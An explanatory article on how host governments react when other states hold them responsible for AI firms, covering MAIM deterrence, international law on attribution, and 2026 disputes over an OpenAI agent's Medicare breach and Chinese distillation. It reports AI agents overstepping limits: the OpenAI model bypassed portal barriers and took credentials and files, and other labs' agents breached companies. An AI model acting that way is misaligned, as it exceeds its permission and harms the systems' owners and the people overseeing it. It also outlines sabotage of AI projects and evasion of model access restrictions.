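# How governments respond when they are held responsible for their AI firms

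## What does it mean to hold a government responsible for its AI firms?

Holding a government responsible for its AI firms means making it answer to other states for what private companies on its territory build or do. The host government is the government of the state where the firm is based or does the work that the other state objects to. The accusing state is the state that protests, imposes sanctions or makes threats over the firm's conduct.

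The question arises because private companies do most of the work at the frontier of AI, while treaties and threats are made between governments. Frontier labs, the firms that develop the most capable AI models, include OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta in the United States. A foreign government that fears what OpenAI is training cannot sign a treaty with OpenAI, and its usual tools (diplomatic protests, sanctions and military threats) are all directed at the US government.

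*Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) explains where such a fear could come from. Several American developers openly aim to build systems that outperform people at most or all cognitive tasks, and another country's government might expect the United States to use a lead in such systems to undermine that country's survival. The fear is therefore about what a state would do with systems that companies build.

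Some observers already treat a company's plans as its country's. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (2026) describes one case. After prominent scientists called for a moratorium on superintelligence (AI far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks), critics replied that each state would have an incentive to break it. The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank in Washington, cited Alibaba as an example, because its chief executive had just announced a roadmap to superintelligence and more than $53 billion of investment. That announcement is good evidence of what Alibaba wants, but we can infer the Chinese government's position from it only if the government backs the plan or would decline to stop it.

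Accidents raise the same problem on a smaller scale. By August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all reported that their models had broken into other companies' computer systems. *Who is liable when AI goes rogue* (Scarcella and Merken, 2026) treated the breaches as a question of legal liability. When the victim is abroad, its government can also take the matter up with the host government, and there may be more than one host. Csernatoni and Pawlak note that China-linked groups used Anthropic's model Claude against foreign governments in 2025. A victim could blame China for the groups or the United States for Anthropic.

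### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, March 2025) introduced the best-known proposal for using threats to restrain AI projects, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). MAIM is meant to deter any one state's aggressive bid for dominance through AI, which means preventing the bid by threatening harm that would outweigh its benefit.

The argument is that rivals have a reason to stop a state from building superintelligence, whether or not they expect it to keep control of the system. If the state keeps control, it may be able to dominate every other state. If it loses control, the system endangers everyone. Rivals also have the means to stop the project, since a large AI project depends on data centers, electricity and cooling that an enemy can disrupt. A state that tries to build superintelligence can therefore expect rivals to disable its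 project, which gives it little reason to try.

The name MAIM echoes mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which each side can destroy the other even after absorbing a first strike. Unlike nuclear retaliation, which punishes an attack that has already happened, sabotage under MAIM would stop the project from succeeding.

Hendrycks and colleagues describe a ladder of measures. It starts with espionage and moves to covert sabotage, for example by insiders who tamper with a model or hackers who degrade its training. Open cyberattacks on power or cooling come next, then physical attacks on data centers, and finally wider hostilities. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, adds other steps, including assassinating leading researchers and detonating nuclear weapons high in the atmosphere to destroy electronics. He thinks each step up is much less likely than the one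 below it.

This is partly a forecast and partly a recommendation. Hendrycks and colleagues deny that they advocate attacks. They argue that great powers would be tempted to sabotage a threatening project anyway, and that the right stabilizing measures could turn that temptation into an orderly system of deterrence. AI Frontiers' *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* restates this position. Critics dispute several parts of it, including the assumption that states can see how far a rival has progressed. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* and Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* both question that assumption. The debate was still unresolved in October 2026, when *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* cited authors on both sides.

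Delaney breaks the forecast into three steps, with the United States as the leader and China as the saboteur. He estimates about a 70% chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone got superintelligence. If China did expect that, he estimates about a 60% chance that it would act forcefully enough to delay American AI by at least six months. If it did so, he estimates about a 60% chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. The chance of all three is about 25%. These are one researcher's guesses, but the forecast depends on the last one, which is about how a threatened host government would react.

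*Superintelligence Strategy* gives private firms a small role. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that corporations finance AI projects, and they prefer light-touch legislation to nationalization. But when they discuss deterrence, they treat a state and its AI project as if they were one actor. They say little about how a threat against the state would change the firm's conduct.

The gap matters because the strategy treats nations and nonstate actors differently. *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI*, a post defending the strategy, argues that powerful nations can deter each other but that "nonstate actors cannot be subject to robust deterrence". By nonstate actors it means terrorists, and it proposes keeping advanced chips away from them. A frontier lab fits neither group. It owns enormous buildings at known addresses, so it is vulnerable to threats of sabotage in a way that a terrorist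 cell is not. But it has no army, cannot make a treaty, and answers to investors who may think the danger of sabotage is the government's problem.

Delaney treats the United States as a single actor for simplicity, though he acknowledges that independent companies make many of the key decisions. He defends this simplification by predicting that the US government would take a more active role once China began its sabotage. That seems right, but a more active role could mean restraining the labs, seizing them, or arming to protect them, and these would look very different to Beijing.

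### Three ways of holding a government answerable

An accusing state can treat the firm's act as the host state's own. Lawyers call this attribution (outside the law, the word means establishing who carried out an act). The standard text is a set of articles on state responsibility by the International Law Commission (2001), a United Nations body of legal experts. To establish a wrongful act under Article 2, an accuser has to show that the conduct is attributable to the state and that it breaches one of the state's international obligations.

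The acts of a state's own organs count as its acts, as do those of private bodies that exercise governmental authority under its law and people who act on its instructions or under its direction or control. Other private conduct can become the state's own if the state later "acknowledges and adopts" it.

The test for attributing a group's acts to a state can be demanding. In the 1980s the United States supported the contras, rebels fighting the government of Nicaragua, and Nicaragua argued that everything they did was attributable to Washington. The International Court of Justice held the United States responsible for its own support, but for the contras' acts only in particular instances where it had taken part and given directions. General dependence and support were not enough. A tribunal for the former Yugoslavia later accepted a looser test of "overall control", though it was deciding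 the criminal guilt of individuals and not the responsibility of a state.

Under the stricter test, government contracts and subsidies would not make a lab's conduct attributable to the government. Just Security's *Governing AI Agents Globally* similarly concludes that the actions of AI agents, systems that act without continuous human oversight, are not directly attributable to a state. A firm's conduct would be attributable if it broke into a foreign network on official instructions. This could happen in practice, since Just Security also describes a new American program for cyber operations by private companies against foreign criminal groups.

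The second way is to blame the host government for carelessly failing to prevent what the firm did, while still treating the act as the firm's own. The International Court of Justice took this approach in its advisory opinion on climate change of July 23, 2025. ELAW's *Obligations of States in Respect of Climate Change* (2025) quotes the Court's holding that a state may be responsible if it fails to take the necessary regulatory and legislative measures to limit emissions by private actors under its jurisdiction. The duty to regulate businesses falls on the state, and the opinion creates no direct obligations for the businesses themselves, as Chatham House's *The ICJ's climate ruling* (2025) points out.

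It is less certain whether a similar duty covers AI. Just Security writes that international law "arguably" obliges states to take care over AI agents developed on their territory. It adds that responsibility usually arises for foreseeable harms, which makes the duty hard to apply when an agent's behavior is unpredictable. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) goes further, arguing that states are already obliged to regulate AI to reduce the risk of human extinction. It bases this obligation on the right to life and on the precautionary principle, which holds that uncertainty is no excuse for delay when the harm may be irreversible. The paper presents this argument as filling a gap in the literature, and no court has adopted it.

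Whether a government is responsible for harm caused by its AI firm can depend on the standard of blame. Under a due diligence standard, a government is at fault only if it failed to take reasonable steps to prevent the harm. Those steps may have to be considerable. A&O Shearman's *The ICJ and the climate crisis* describes the climate standard as "stringent". Under strict responsibility, the government answers for its firm's conduct no matter what steps it took to prevent the harm.

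A hypothetical example shows how the two rules affect a host government's incentives. Suppose precautions cost the government 8 units and cut the yearly chance of a serious incident from 10% to 4%, and the accusing state imposes a penalty of 100 units if an incident occurs. Under strict responsibility, the precautions lower the expected penalty from 10 units to 4. The government saves less than it spends, so it does not take them. Under due diligence, the same precautions exempt it from the penalty and save it 10 units, so it takes them. However, due diligence requires the accusing state to observe and judge the precautions. Strict responsibility does not, and with a large enough penalty it rewards care beyond the minimum that due diligence requires.

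Lastly, an accusing state can coerce the host government regardless of the law. In 2023 the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky called for an international moratorium on frontier AI whose members would "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) describes the proposal as extending to countries outside the agreement. Such a country could be attacked even though it had broken no promise, and even if the data center belonged to a company that its government barely supervised.

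MAIM is coercion of this kind, since it rests on fear for survival and requires no breach of law, but it combines sabotage with triadic coercion. Sabotage can stop a lab's work directly, without the host government's help. Triadic coercion threatens or punishes the host state to make it act against a private group on its territory, which works only if the host is able and willing to act.

A state that has suffered a wrongful act may respond to the state responsible with countermeasures, which are steps that would otherwise be unlawful. A finding of attribution or negligence can therefore make such pressure lawful. Countermeasures may not include the use of force, so they would never justify the airstrike.

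### Five reactions

A host government under such pressure can regulate the firm more strictly by imposing binding rules, for example on testing or security, while leaving it privately owned. The government need not admit that it is giving in to pressure. Delaney suggests, for instance, that the US government could slow its labs and cite its own worries about safety.

A government can take over the firm. This can range from a controlling stake or compulsory direction to full nationalization. As a side effect, work that a lab does under the state's direction becomes legally attributable to the state.

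Concealment means hiding a project, its progress or its incidents from other states. The government may run the project itself or help a firm keep its secret. Delaney gives the example of a state that appears to accept a limit but secretly tries to build superintelligence.

A government disowns a firm when it claims, truly or falsely, that the firm acted without its knowledge or support. AI agents may make such claims harder to check. Csernatoni and Pawlak describe a system in which about 17,000 people controlled an average of nearly ninety agents each, and warn that authorship and accountability become much harder to trace at that scale.

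Finally, the host government can defend the firm by threatening to retaliate against anyone who attacks or punishes it. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) proposes a similar policy for the United States, with credible commitments to respond to theft, sabotage or coercion aimed at American AI, for instance through economic sanctions. The proposal covers cases where firms are victims and does not address what the United States should do when a firm has given another state good cause to complain. A government takes on responsibility for a firm's earlier conduct if it adopts that conduct as its own, but defending the firm from attack does not in itself amount to adopting it.

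Governments can combine these reactions or move from one to another. A government might defend a lab abroad while tightening the rules at home, or disown a breach in its first statement and regulate the firm a month later. It might also take over a lab to conceal it. The accusing state sees only part of this, and may respond to the government's public defiance without knowing that it is restraining the lab in private.

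### Stable deterrence

Deterrence is stable when no side gains by breaking the limit, striking early or escalating after an accident. Governments' reactions differ in how they affect these three incentives, and the same reaction can weaken one while strengthening another.

*The Closing Window* (2026) argues that states must believe others will detect violations of the limit and respond with consequences. It acknowledges that leaders might hesitate to take the most extreme measures. The host government also needs assurance, a credible promise that the threatened consequences will not follow if it complies. If it expects sabotage whether or not it complies, it has little reason to restrain its labs.

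A state is more tempted to strike early when it thinks it is losing its chance to act. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that states unable to carry out cyberattacks or sabotage may also escalate, because they may see few other ways to survive a rival's bid for dominance. It also observes that MAIM works only if the key stakeholders already believe in it. Where the labs are private, those stakeholders presumably include executives and board members, some of whom may never have taken the threat seriously.

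The breach of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, is a mild example of an accident. According to Open Forum's *Running amok*, the company at first took the intrusion for a deliberate attack by a frontier lab. *Running amok* adds "presumably Chinese", but the remark it quotes from Hugging Face's chief executive mentions only a frontier lab. The intruders turned out to be OpenAI's agents. Hugging Face could wait for the facts, but a government that made the same mistake about an intrusion into its power grid would have to decide, perhaps within hours, whether to believe the host government's explanation.

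## What have governments done so far when other states complained about their AI firms?

Two disputes in 2026 are early examples. Australia complained about a break-in by an OpenAI agent, and no reply from the US government was reported. In the same month, the United States accused six Chinese companies of copying the abilities of American models, and the Chinese government defended the companies.

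### The Medicare breach

On June 18, 2026, an OpenAI agent gained unauthorized access to the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. According to Mediafax's *Compania OpenAI și-a cerut scuze public*, OpenAI was training and evaluating models internally, and one of them had to research public spending on medicines for skin conditions in Victoria. When the portal denied it some of the information, the model got around the barriers.

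OpenAI said the agent ran commands, wrote files, and took internal files, login credentials and aggregate statistics. The company and the Australian government both said it did not reach patients' records. Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, called the information "not particularly sensitive" and compared the intrusion to climbing a fence that was not very high. ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026) reports that he was worried because nobody had asked the agent to climb it.

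OpenAI discovered the breach in August but told the Australian government only on September 10, in an email to a department's generic address. Marles had met Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, about a week earlier. Officials were unsure what the agent had done until OpenAI gave them a technical briefing on September 22.

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese then confronted Altman by telephone while they were both in New York for the United Nations General Assembly. He made the breach public on September 24, saying he had expressed Australia's "extreme concern" and that OpenAI had taken "way too long" to report it. He also launched a taskforce led by his department. According to *OpenAI Australia data breach reinforces PM Albanese’s AI safeguards push* (Pearlman, 2026), its job was to find out whether the breach broke any laws and where Australia's laws and procedures fell short. Albanese said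 the inquiry would consider criminal charges against OpenAI and examine why Australian security agencies had failed to notice the intrusion.

OpenAI apologized and set up its own Australian task force. In early October its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, repeated the apology before Parliament's Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence (White, *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach*). Anthropic appeared at the same hearing, and both companies said they would welcome a law requiring them to report breaches by their agents. They acknowledged that reporting was currently voluntary.

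On November 10 the Australian government accepted all 18 recommendations of its review. It plans to introduce legislation in 2027 to create a regulator that can penalize AI companies and independently evaluate their models, according to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. It will also consider a new criminal offense, "failure to prevent", which a company would commit if its model did harm and the company had not taken reasonable steps to stop it, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. The offense would apply a due diligence standard to the firm instead of its government.

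OpenAI itself will probably escape punishment. Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that the agent broke no current law, and that the federal police never opened an investigation, because nobody had formally reported a crime. So neither the police nor a court has tested the conclusion that the breach was legal.

Press coverage of the breach between September and November mentions neither a US government reply nor an Australian request for one, though officials may have spoken privately. On the day of Albanese's announcement, President Trump, who was about to host Chinese leader Xi Jinping at the White House, said that both sides agreed AI needed no new controls, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Australia PM criticizes OpenAI over security breach*. This was the nearest thing to a public US position, although Trump was not answering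 Australia. His remark suggests that a request for stricter regulation of OpenAI would have been poorly received. Five days later, the White House signed a voluntary safety accord with leading AI firms, but there is no sign that Australia's complaint prompted it.

### Why an ally would go to the company

OpenAI could supply most of what Australia wanted, including an account of what the agent had done, details of the vulnerability it had used, and an apology. The US government would have had to ask OpenAI for the first two. Australia also does not need a home government's consent to regulate foreign companies that do business there, and OpenAI had a commercial reason to cooperate. Within a week of the announcement, Albanese had praised the company as constructive and open.

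A complaint to the US government would have been harder to make. Under a due diligence standard, Australia would have had to argue that the United States was careless in failing to regulate OpenAI. The US government could have replied that it had been no more careless than Australia, which had no such rules either. Rebecca Johnson, an AI evaluation expert at the University of Sydney, told Pearlman's newspaper that Australia had no federal oversight of AI models.

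The breach also did little damage. Albanese called it serious but not "malicious", and said there was no evidence of harm. A quarrel could have been expensive, because his government was trying to attract AI investment. Marles had gone to California in early September to discuss working with American companies on their most advanced models.

Australia put some pressure on governments, without singling out the United States. On September 21 it joined more than 20 other countries in backing a call by the leaders of Finland and Norway to control frontier models. Pearlman writes that the Australian government used the breach to strengthen its case for joining.

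Dealing directly with the company has limits. OpenAI can apologize and promise to report sooner, and Australia can write laws to fine it next time, but only American authorities can order it to stop a training run in the United States. An ally would probably turn to the US government if a breach did grave damage or the company refused to cooperate. Until that happens, the US government can avoid choosing between restraining its labs and defending them.

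### The distillation dispute

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, usually more capable, model. In 2024, for example, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with a second OpenAI model, and assembled 10,750 training examples in two languages. They used these to improve an Alibaba model. Khaleej Times' *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), which describes the project, notes that distillation is not illegal and that developers in many countries use it. OpenAI and Anthropic both restrict using their models' outputs to build competing systems, though.

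American companies made the first accusations. In February, as Just Security recounts, Anthropic reported over 16 million exchanges with Claude from more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts, which it attributed to DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax. OpenAI told a congressional committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions. The White House took up the complaint in April with a memo blaming "industrial-scale" campaigns by foreign entities, mainly in China. Lawfare was "underwhelmed" by the memo's remedies, such as sharing information with companies about the attacks. The State Department also cabled its diplomats about warning other countries of the risks of distilled models, according to Dawn's *US State Department orders global warning about alleged AI theft by DeepSeek*.

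The dispute became one between governments in July, when US Commerce Department officials raised it with Chinese regulators at meetings in Chengdu. On July 23, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that when distillation crossed the line into theft of intellectual property, "sanctions and Entity List designations will be on the table". Companies on the Entity List, a trade blacklist, typically need a license to buy products covered by US export rules.

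On September 8 the National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI issued a joint advisory. They said that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI had been extracting capabilities from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since late 2024. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* notes that the agencies listed which models each company had targeted and how it had disguised its requests. The agencies also described companies buying premium subscriptions in bulk and sharing them across teams. CyberScoop quotes the agencies as calling distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' development strategy.

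Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) reports that the agencies thought the Chinese government was probably aware of this, which is only a loose tie to the state. Awareness falls well short of the instructions or control needed to attribute the companies' acts to China. It better supports a claim that China failed to prevent those acts, but that claim would also require an international obligation that China had breached. Chinese policy documents, such as guidance on using AI in manufacturing that eight Chinese agencies published in January, encourage distillation but do not tell companies to distill American models.

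### China's reply

China's Ministry of Commerce answered within a day. In The National Law Review's translation, it called the accusation "baseless and without legal basis". It described distillation as a neutral technique that companies everywhere use, and accused the United States of double standards, saying that American companies extensively distill Chinese models. It objected that American security agencies were serving the interests of individual companies. It offered talks between the two governments, but threatened to "resolutely take countermeasures" if the United States used distillation as a pretext to suppress Chinese AI companies.

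The Foreign Ministry's spokesperson, Mao Ning, also rejected the accusations and attributed China's progress to self-reliance. *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears* (Stan, 2026) points out that this response did not answer the specific allegations, including those about individual companies and shared subscriptions. Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, complained that the US agencies had published no evidence. Both criticisms can be right, because an accusation can be detailed without giving outsiders a way to check it.

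The Commerce Ministry's two defenses are in tension. It called the charge baseless, which suggests that the companies did not do it, but it also called distillation normal, which suggests that it would not matter if they had. The second defense is stronger against a complaint about distillation in general than against one about fraudulent accounts. Chinese developers released their open models for others to use, whereas Anthropic says that the Chinese labs gained access to Claude by deception. The ministry came closest to addressing this difference when it criticized American companies for putting "broad geographical restrictions" in their user agreements.

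Chinese officials were more flexible in private. At the Chengdu meetings they defended distillation as standard practice, but according to a US official they also said they were open to acting where it amounted to theft of intellectual property. They made no concrete commitments. Chinese developers have since asked their industry regulator how to distinguish ordinary use of foreign models from organized collection of those models' outputs, according to one person familiar with the discussions. A government that publicly rejects a complaint may therefore still be willing to restrain its firms, but the evidence here is one official's account of a vague offer, and there is no report that the regulator answered the developers.

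### What followed

The US government had not imposed the threatened sanctions on the six companies by early December, as far as public reports show. Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, wrote in mid-October that the government had put no company on the Entity List over distillation, and later coverage mentions no such listing. The government blacklisted the company Megaspeed in November, but for suspected diversion of AI chips to China, according to Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips*.

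On November 16 the Commerce Department issued a rule against renting advanced chips to Chinese companies through data centers abroad. The rule, which took effect on November 19, requires chip suppliers to get permission before selling to data centers that give Chinese companies large amounts of computing power. The threshold is roughly 330 advanced Nvidia chips. Under guidance issued on December 1, some operators that already provide such services have until February 17, 2027, to get permission.

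The rule was probably not a punishment for distillation. According to VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips*, the department said it wanted to bring controls on remote access closer to those on physical shipments. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, welcomed the rule in a statement about export loopholes that did not mention distillation. Rush Doshi, a former National Security Council official, attributed the timing to an unrelated controversy over Nvidia's chief executive. Still, the rule hurts some of the companies that the agencies had accused, and the Chinese government may not care much whether it was meant as punishment. China's Foreign Ministry promised "necessary measures" in response but did not specify any in the reported remarks.

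Meanwhile, American companies were making distillation harder. Anthropic, for instance, stopped users from editing a conversation's history, a technique that had helped them extract the model's reasoning. These safeguards seem to have worked to some extent. Z.AI had planned to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, in November, but one source told Reuters that the release was delayed partly because of the safeguards, and that the chip rule could push it into 2027. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026), which carries the report, adds that Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power. This evidence comes from anonymous sources, and Lin's *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models* notes that Moonshot has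 denied that distillation explains the progress of its Kimi K3 model.

Like sabotage under MAIM, the safeguards did not require the Chinese government's cooperation. But Anthropic and OpenAI were changing their own systems, so China had little justification for retaliating.

### Defending a firm

By defending its AI firms, China protects an industry it wants to grow and avoids an admission that the accusing state could use to justify sanctions. It may also discourage later demands by showing that public accusations do not produce concessions. The defense can also win support in other countries. China's Commerce Ministry argued that distillation spreads the benefits of AI to developing countries, which presents China's commercial interest as one they share.

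Defending a firm may encourage it to continue, since a company that expects its government to bear the political consequences of a complaint has less reason to change its behavior. The next complaint may then be worse. A government that has called a practice normal would also find it embarrassing to restrict that practice later. Defending the firm can even confirm the accusing state's suspicion that the firm and the government are working together. The Commerce Ministry limited this last risk by defending distillation as a technique without acknowledging the particular acts in the advisory, so it did not adopt them as China's own in the legal sense.

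Threatening retaliation is also risky, because the government's next threat will be less credible if it doesn't follow through. If it does retaliate, the resulting trade conflict may hurt companies that had no part in the original conduct.

Defending a firm deters the accusing state when its expected loss from retaliation is greater than its gain from punishing the firm. Suppose the accusing state would gain 20 units from blacklisting a group of companies and lose 50 from countermeasures. It should hold back if it thinks the chance of countermeasures is above 40%. Now suppose better safeguards have already stopped most of the distillation, so blacklisting would add only 8 units. A chance above 16% is then enough to deter it. The defense would look more successful, even though the companies had already lost most of the benefit of distillation.

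This makes it hard to tell whether China's threat worked. The United States went more than four months without carrying out Bessent's warning, as we would expect if it feared countermeasures. But it had other reasons to wait. Trump hosted Xi in September and expected to meet him again in Shenzhen on November 18 and 19, and new sanctions could have spoiled either meeting. Nearly 200 American startups had urged the government not to cut off Chinese open models, so blacklisting the developers might have hurt American businesses even without retaliation. The safeguards were also making sanctions less necessary. The Commerce Department issued its chip rule two days before the Shenzhen summit, so even if China's threat deterred sanctions, it did not deter other measures that harmed the same companies.

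Australia raised the possibility of criminal charges against OpenAI, and the United States threatened trade sanctions, but neither dispute involved a threat to sabotage an AI project. Both governments complained about things companies had already done, whereas MAIM concerns a system that a state might build in the future. We therefore cannot infer from these cases how a government would react if its data centers were in danger.

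If the accusing state in the example thought that a foreign AI project threatened its survival, stopping the project might be worth 1,000 units to it, and even a guaranteed loss of 50 from countermeasures would not deter it. The host government would have to threaten something far worse, probably military action, and risk war for a private company. China took no such risk for Z.AI or Moonshot. Delaney's forecast depends on whether the United States would take that risk for its own labs. In the one dispute where the United States was the host, Australia made no public demand of it.

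## What decides how a government reacts?

Evidence about military threats has to come from outside AI. The closest comparison is with states that attacked a neighbor to make it stop armed groups operating from its territory.

### Why threats fail against weak governments

In *Triadic Coercion* (2018), the political scientists Wendy Pearlman and Boaz Atzili examined seventy years of Israeli attempts to do this. Their definition of triadic coercion covers only "military threats or strikes" (quoted in English's 2019 review of the book), so it excludes the protests and sanctions seen in the AI disputes.

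A powerful state usually finds it easier to coerce a weak opponent than a strong one. Pearlman and Atzili argue that the reverse is true of triadic coercion, because the host government must be able to restrain the group. Its leaders need cohesion, meaning enough unity to agree that avoiding attack matters more than whatever they gain from the group. They also need capacity, meaning the officials, police and political authority to restrain the group even when this is unpopular. Heavier bombing gives a government a stronger reason to act, but it does not provide the cohesion or capacity the government lacks.

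In Egypt the strategy first failed and then succeeded, according to the interview *Wendy Pearlman and Boaz Atzili, Triadic Coercion*. In the decade after 1949, Palestinians crossed into Israel from Egyptian-controlled territory and sometimes attacked soldiers or civilians, and Israel retaliated against Egyptian state targets. This achieved little in the early 1950s because King Farouk's government and the officers who overthrew it wanted to prevent the raids but lacked the policing power and authority in the Gaza Strip to do so. The Suez War of 1956 and the reforms that followed made President Nasser's regime much stronger. Egypt then took measures along the border that stopped the attacks.

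Nasser also learned from the war that he could not win a confrontation with Israel, which gave him more reason to prevent the raids. His fear and his strength grew together, so we can't tell from the comparison how much each contributed. But fear alone would probably not have been enough, since the earlier governments had already wanted the raids to stop.

Israel's pressure on Syria failed more clearly. After the Baath Party seized power in 1963, rival factions within it gave Palestinian guerrillas unprecedented support and autonomy. Israel carried out heavy strikes and demanded that Syria "take responsibility" for the border. *Triadic Coercion* (Pearlman and Atzili, 2019) attributes the failure of the strikes to the same factional divisions that had helped the guerrillas.

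States sometimes use the strategy even when it has little chance of working. During Israel's war with Hezbollah in 2006, the Israeli chief of staff proposed cutting Lebanon's electricity and fuel in stages until its government took responsibility. When a minister asked whether that government could stop Hezbollah even if it wanted to, the chief of staff reportedly replied that this was "not my business". Pearlman and Atzili attribute such choices to strategic culture, the beliefs and habits that make force seem the proper response whether or not it works. A host government may therefore face threats over an AI firm it cannot restrain.

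A review in South Asian Voices applies the theory to India's neighbors. During the 1990s Bhutan ignored Indian insurgents who had moved onto its territory. After diplomatic pressure from India, Bhutan's army drove them out in December 2003 with Indian logistical and medical help. The reviewer counts Bhutan as a strong host. However, the theory measures strength partly by control of territory, which Bhutan may not have had while foreign insurgents were living there. Anyone applying the theory this way risks calling a host strong because it eventually acted.

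The review's other example is closer to MAIM. In the mid-1980s Pakistan's intelligence service was supporting Sikh separatists in India, and India responded with covert attacks inside Pakistan. The heads of the two intelligence services eventually agreed to stop. Pakistan's military ruler, Zia-ul-Haq, firmly controlled the country and did not want to cooperate, so the case suggests that pressure can work on a strong and defiant host. But Pakistan only had to end its own support for the separatists, which is easier than restraining an independent group.

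Sobelman (2023), in *Re-conceptualizing triangular coercion in International Relations*, puts less weight on regime type. In his account, a state that has no leverage over its target puts pressure on a third party that has some. Success depends on how much leverage the third party has and how vulnerable the target is to it. In one of his successful cases, the Soviet Union pressured the United States in 1973 and forced it to coerce Israel. The United States was a rival superpower, so pressure can work even on a host with a strong military.

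### How far do AI firms resemble armed groups?

The US government has considerable leverage over US AI labs. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to two of its models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, for foreign nationals, including its own employees. According to the Miami Herald's *The White House asks Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 days after release*, Fable 5 was unavailable within hours of the letter's arrival.

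Anthropic disabled both models for all customers, although it said the government had not given it detailed written support for its position. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* gives the reported reason as a possible way around Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards, not a foreign complaint. Customers regained access to Fable 5 on July 1, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*.

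Hezbollah would be very unlikely to comply with a letter from the Lebanese government, whereas an AI lab cannot resist by force and its managers have to obey the law to stay in business. But the June order restricted models that Anthropic had already released, and the government might find it harder to check whether a lab had really stopped a training run.

A lab's dependence on chips can also make the host government unnecessary, as the American rule of November on renting chips abroad illustrates.

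AI firms are less like armed groups in what they offer the host government. Egypt's governments in the early 1950s wanted the border raids to stop, whereas the United States wants its AI industry to grow. Nvidia, which designs most of the chips that American labs use, is worth about $6 trillion, according to Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026). A government that restrains its labs may lose tax revenue and military advantages, and may anger investors who vote and donate.

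Firms can also lobby the officials who would have to restrain them. *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026), by the American watchdog group POGO, estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent about $7.5 million on federal lobbying between July and September 2026, 61% more than a year earlier. Infobae notes that the three firms' filings total only $5.79 million and attributes the gap to differences in accounting. Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026) reports that Meta spent another $5.9 million.

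We can't infer from this spending how much influence the companies have. They may be spending more because they are failing to persuade lawmakers. POGO cites a count of at least 99 AI bills in the current Congress, about half of them meant to reduce harms. The companies also want different things, and some favor more oversight. Still, lobbying could divide a government that would otherwise be united enough to act.

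So far the US government has mostly asked the labs to regulate themselves. Under the White House accord of September 2026, the labs promised to appoint outside auditors by the end of the year. An independent committee is due to meet by January 31, 2027, to judge whether they are complying (iDNES.cz, *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?*, 2026). In October the government's new Super Intelligence Force told labs to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, 2026). The June order suggests that the government could go much further.

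Farouk's Egypt was willing to act but unable. The United States today may have the opposite problem, and on Pearlman and Atzili's theory, being able but unwilling should make it a promising target, because a threat can change what a government wants more easily than what it can do. They add in the *Preface and Acknowledgments* to their book that Arab governments' relations with armed groups depended less on ideology than on fear for their political survival. An American president might likewise accept a rival's demand if resisting it seemed more dangerous politically.

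But the comparison with Egypt is seriously limited, because Nasser's strong regime was militarily weaker than the state threatening it, while the United States and China have both strong regimes and strong militaries. The capacity that lets them restrain a lab also lets them hide a data center or retaliate. Pearlman and Atzili's theory helps identify which hosts are able to comply, but it is less useful for predicting whether a host with other options would choose to.

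### The principal-agent account

Berman and Lake (2019), in *Proxy Wars*, approach that choice through principal-agent theory, which concerns how one party, the principal, gets another, the agent, to do a job when their interests differ. Here the principal is a powerful state that wants its agent, a local ally or proxy, to suppress violence. The book's nine cases range from Denmark under the Nazis to contemporary Afghanistan.

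Berman and Lake found that a proxy typically complied when the principal tailored rewards and punishments to the proxy's domestic politics. When the threat to the principal grew, or the job became more burdensome for the proxy, the principal used stronger incentives and the proxy made more effort. If their interests were too far apart, the principal had to act directly or admit that it could not control the situation through a proxy.

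An AI dispute contains two relationships of this kind. The accusing state wants the host government to restrain a lab, and the host government wants the lab to follow its rules. Either can fail without the other. The US government might sincerely order a lab to stop a training run and then fail to notice that the lab continued, or it might never give the order.

Direct action also differs in each relationship. An accusing state that gives up on the host government can sabotage the data center, while a host government that gives up on supervising a lab can take it over.

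Trust is a problem in both relationships. A host may relax its rules once the threat has passed, and the accusing state may be unable to tell. The accusing state may also be unable to reassure a compliant host credibly.

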